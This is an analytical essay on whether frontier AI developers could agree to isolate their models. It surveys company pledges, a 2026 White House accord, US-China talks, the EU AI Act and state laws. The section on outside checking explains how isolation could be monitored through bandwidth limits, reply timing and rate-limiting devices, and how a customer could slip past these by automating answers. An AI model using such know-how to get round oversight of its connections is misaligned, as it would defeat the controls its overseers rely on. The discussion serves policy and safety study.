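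Both companies restricted their own systems in 2026, Anthropic after dropping its pledge. Losing a promise therefore matters less than it may seem, because a company that has promised nothing can still stop when it is frightened enough. But the promises never concerned strict isolation. Under its November rules, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes only during research, then relies on alignment tests and monitoring once its staff use them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on those rules, says that OpenAI can stop the output of a model used in research within 35 seconds of an instruction.

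### What a signature can show

People say they are willing to slow down much more often than they make a binding promise to do so. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Musk may have been sincere. Like the developers in the invented game, rivals can all prefer joint isolation and still integrate, because each acts on what it expects the others to do. Each could therefore sincerely sign a letter calling for joint isolation. This makes the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, weak evidence about what the signers' employers will do next. They would be stronger evidence if signing had required a sacrifice, for instance if a laboratory had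 attached a date after which it would restrict its systems.

Surveys have the same weakness. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society to say what the laboratories should do, and 51 replied. Fifty of them agreed that laboratories should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. That is a majority of those invited, even if all 41 who didn't reply were opposed. But the experts were judging what laboratories ought to do, and a laboratory can agree that it ought to be careful and still decide that it would fall too far behind its rivals. Leading laboratories have since made risk assessments and capability tests routine, and neither requires a company to fall far behind. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which could have set it back much further, lasted less than two and a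 half years.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's appeal, and that Altman said OpenAI also intended to place outside evaluators in its development teams. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

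A rival matched the first step within days because laboratories can admit evaluators without slowing down. They have made less visible progress on the second step, which requires them to slow down together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that his company had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework, but he gave no details.

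Meta's position may also be less settled than Zuckerberg's reply suggested. On 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" if people were to keep control of much more intelligent systems, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The American government now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".)

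### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either.

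Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) emphasises that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord sets no common auditor and no single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

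The clause of the accord that bears directly on isolation, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is that the controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An AI that only gives advice and has no connection to other systems would easily meet that standard, but so would an agent with access to a thousand customers' payment systems, as long as its owner intended that access and it stayed within its limits. The accord therefore restricts unintended access but lets each company decide how far to integrate its AI. It might slightly reward isolation, since an auditor has less to examine in a system with fewer connections.

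The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for each board committee to meet by 31 January. These deadlines will make it easier to see which signatories have kept their commitments.

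A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but it could still face legal trouble. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it broke its public promises. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act against a listed company that misled its investors, which now matters to Anthropic. Customers might also write the accord's terms into their contracts, and insurers or courts might come to treat them as the normal standard of care, so the accord could eventually affect companies that never signed it.

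### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement among American companies does not bind their Chinese rivals. InfoCom reports that Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would get ahead. Any limits he would accept at home therefore probably depend on what China accepts.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before travelling to Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aims were to share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

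After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement. "Involved" is also vague enough to cover both an officer who approves each shot and one who sets a weapon to automatic in the morning and reads the report at night. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

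The dialogue does not require anyone to isolate an AI system, and neither government has announced a benefit for doing so. The dialogue could still make later limits easier to agree on. Governments that hear about each other's accidents may come to expect larger losses from integration, and common tests would give them a shared way to describe the danger. But this is slow, and either government can end the dialogue at any time.

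### Laws in Europe and American states

The European Union's AI Act binds companies much more firmly. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and demand that the developer withdraw a model from the European market.

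None of these duties prevents a developer from connecting its model to tools. But the Act treats a model's autonomy and the tools it can use as reasons for placing it in the most strictly regulated class, so the developer of a borderline model might gain something by isolating it. The developer of a leading model would gain little, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in that class.

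The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, are the closest it comes to requiring an adviser. People must be able to understand such a system, overrule it and stop it, which amounts to a human on the loop. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also exempts military systems and most research on models before their release, the two areas where competition may be strongest.

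Even a law requiring isolation would need large enough penalties to work. In the two-developer game with an accident loss of 20, a penalty must exceed 10 points to restore isolation. A lone integrator in that game ends up with 60 points, so a fine of 3 per cent would take only 1.8. The power to remove a model from the European market is a much stronger threat, at least for a company with many European customers.

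American states have mostly turned the companies' own frameworks into law. GovAI notes that these frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has adopted a law on audits. Audits can check whether a company meets a standard, so they lead to isolation only if the standard requires it.

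California's approach may discourage ambitious promises. A developer can be fined for connecting a model to the network if its framework promised to keep the model off it, but not if the framework promised only to monitor the model. But a $1 million fine is trivial for companies that raise tens of billions, so concern for their reputation may influence them more.

Congress has been considering stronger measures. According to InfoCom, OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, which would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators. Three senators from both parties were drafting another bill, which would let the commerce secretary test models before release. With that power, the secretary could reward isolation by clearing a model for use without tools sooner than for use with them.

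| Arrangement | How firmly it binds | Would it require isolation? | Would it reward isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The company can rewrite it | No | Slightly, because isolation helps in arguing that a model is safe |
| OpenAI's rules of November 2026 | The company can rewrite them | From the internet during training, but not afterwards | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Slightly, because there is less to audit |
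| US–China dialogue | No binding limits | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Fines and withdrawal from the market | No, though one use will need two people's confirmation | Slightly, for borderline models |
| California's SB 53 | Small fines | Only if a company promises it | No, and it may discourage such promises |

### How many developers would have to agree

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. For five of the accord's six signatories, training them is the main AI business or a large part of it, and about five Chinese companies are close behind. Ten parties is a manageable number for a negotiation, but less so for a promise like Anthropic's, which applies only when *all* competitors at the frontier have strong protections. If Anthropic had a 90 per cent chance of being confident about each of nine rivals, and these judgements were independent, it would have only a 39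 per cent chance of being confident about all nine.

Thousands of customers also decide whether to integrate AI. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can stop all of them from integrating it by refusing to connect it to anything. But if another developer publishes a comparable open model, anyone can download that model and connect it to whatever they like. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the leading ones.

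How long an agreement among the leading developers could last without the open ones depends on how much it slows its members. The following times assume that open models continue to improve at the present rate:

| Effect of the agreement on its members | Time until open models catch up |
|---|---|
| Progress stops | 4 months |
| Progress is half as fast | 8 months |
| Progress is a fifth slower | 20 months |

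The real times may be longer, because open developers learn much from the leading models and would have less to copy. But an agreement that only a few closed laboratories joined would clearly not hold for a decade. It might still be worth having, because four months is long enough for software companies to fix many of the weaknesses that a new model can find, before anyone can run an equally capable model without restrictions.

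### Whether an outsider could check

Rivals will keep to a common limit more readily if they can confirm that others do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways states could oversee AI that runs on thousands of advanced chips, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance, but that nobody had yet built or properly tested most of the technology.

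An isolated AI system that only advises people needs very little bandwidth, which makes its isolation easier to inspect. A person reads about 250 words a minute, or 25 characters a second, so ten thousand people reading without a break would need about 2 megabits per second. A single fast data-centre link can carry 100 gigabits per second, 50,000 times as much. An inspector could therefore allow one slow link and cut the other cables. Copying a one-terabyte model out through that link would take about 46 days, and somebody would probably notice.

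A slow link doesn't prove that people are reading the answers. The customer could feed every answer straight into a program that carries it out, and even a very short answer can be a command to delete a database. Inspectors would have to visit customers as well as the data centre, or find a sign of automation they could detect from the data centre.

The timing of the questions might be such a sign, because a person can't read a page of text and send a thoughtful reply in a tenth of a second, all day and all night. Inspectors could go further and require a device that releases each answer no faster than a person could read it. A customer could still connect the answers to a program, but a series of steps that each depend on the last would take as long as if a person had read every answer, so the customer would gain much less by cheating. Customers could still run thousands of separate tasks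 in parallel, and the delay would also slow useful work that needs no human reading.

Checking a laboratory's internal use is harder. The inspector can't cut the cables, because researchers need access to the training computers. The evaluators Amodei and Altman want to bring inside might help if they can examine the internal networks and publish what they find. An inspector from a rival country would presumably get much less access than METR and Redwood Research had in their trial review of OpenAI.

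### The price of an agreement

A successful agreement would also have drawbacks, including weaker competition. According to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that if the large laboratories coordinate their pace, American courts might treat this as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thought none was needed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could let them set the rules for everyone else and so preserve their lead.

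Gomez's concern is reasonable, although he has a commercial interest in raising it. A company with thousands of employees can assign a team to audits more easily than one with fifty. Secrecy makes the problem worse. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies about the rules for frontier models, and reports that smaller laboratories are unhappy that they cannot see the result. Rules that applied only above a high level of capability would spare most small companies, although an ambitious one would eventually reach that level.

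Isolation could also concentrate power more directly. If only a laboratory's own staff can consult its best model, they have advice that no customer, competitor or government can get. A model that everyone can use is more dangerous in some respects, but it gives nobody a private advantage. An agreement to isolate the most capable systems would therefore need rules about who may ask them questions, and somebody outside the laboratory to enforce those rules.

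The benefits that everyone gives up are easier to estimate. AI raised output by about half at the software company that He and colleagues studied. A common limit that removed the whole gain would reduce such a company's output by about a third, though an isolated adviser would preserve part of the gain. Managers of a single firm might accept that loss for safety. Across an economy, medicines and repairs would arrive later, and the people waiting for them might reasonably ask for evidence that the danger justified the delay.

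An agreement also raises the reward for breaking it, because a developer gains more by integrating its AI while its rivals are isolated than by doing so after they have all integrated theirs. The Soviet Union seems to have gained little from its secret biological weapons, but a secretly integrated AI might be worth much more, particularly if it speeds up development of the next one. Honest members can limit their losses by keeping the agreement short and renewable and by staying ready to reconnect their own systems quickly, though that readiness also makes them harder for the others to trust.
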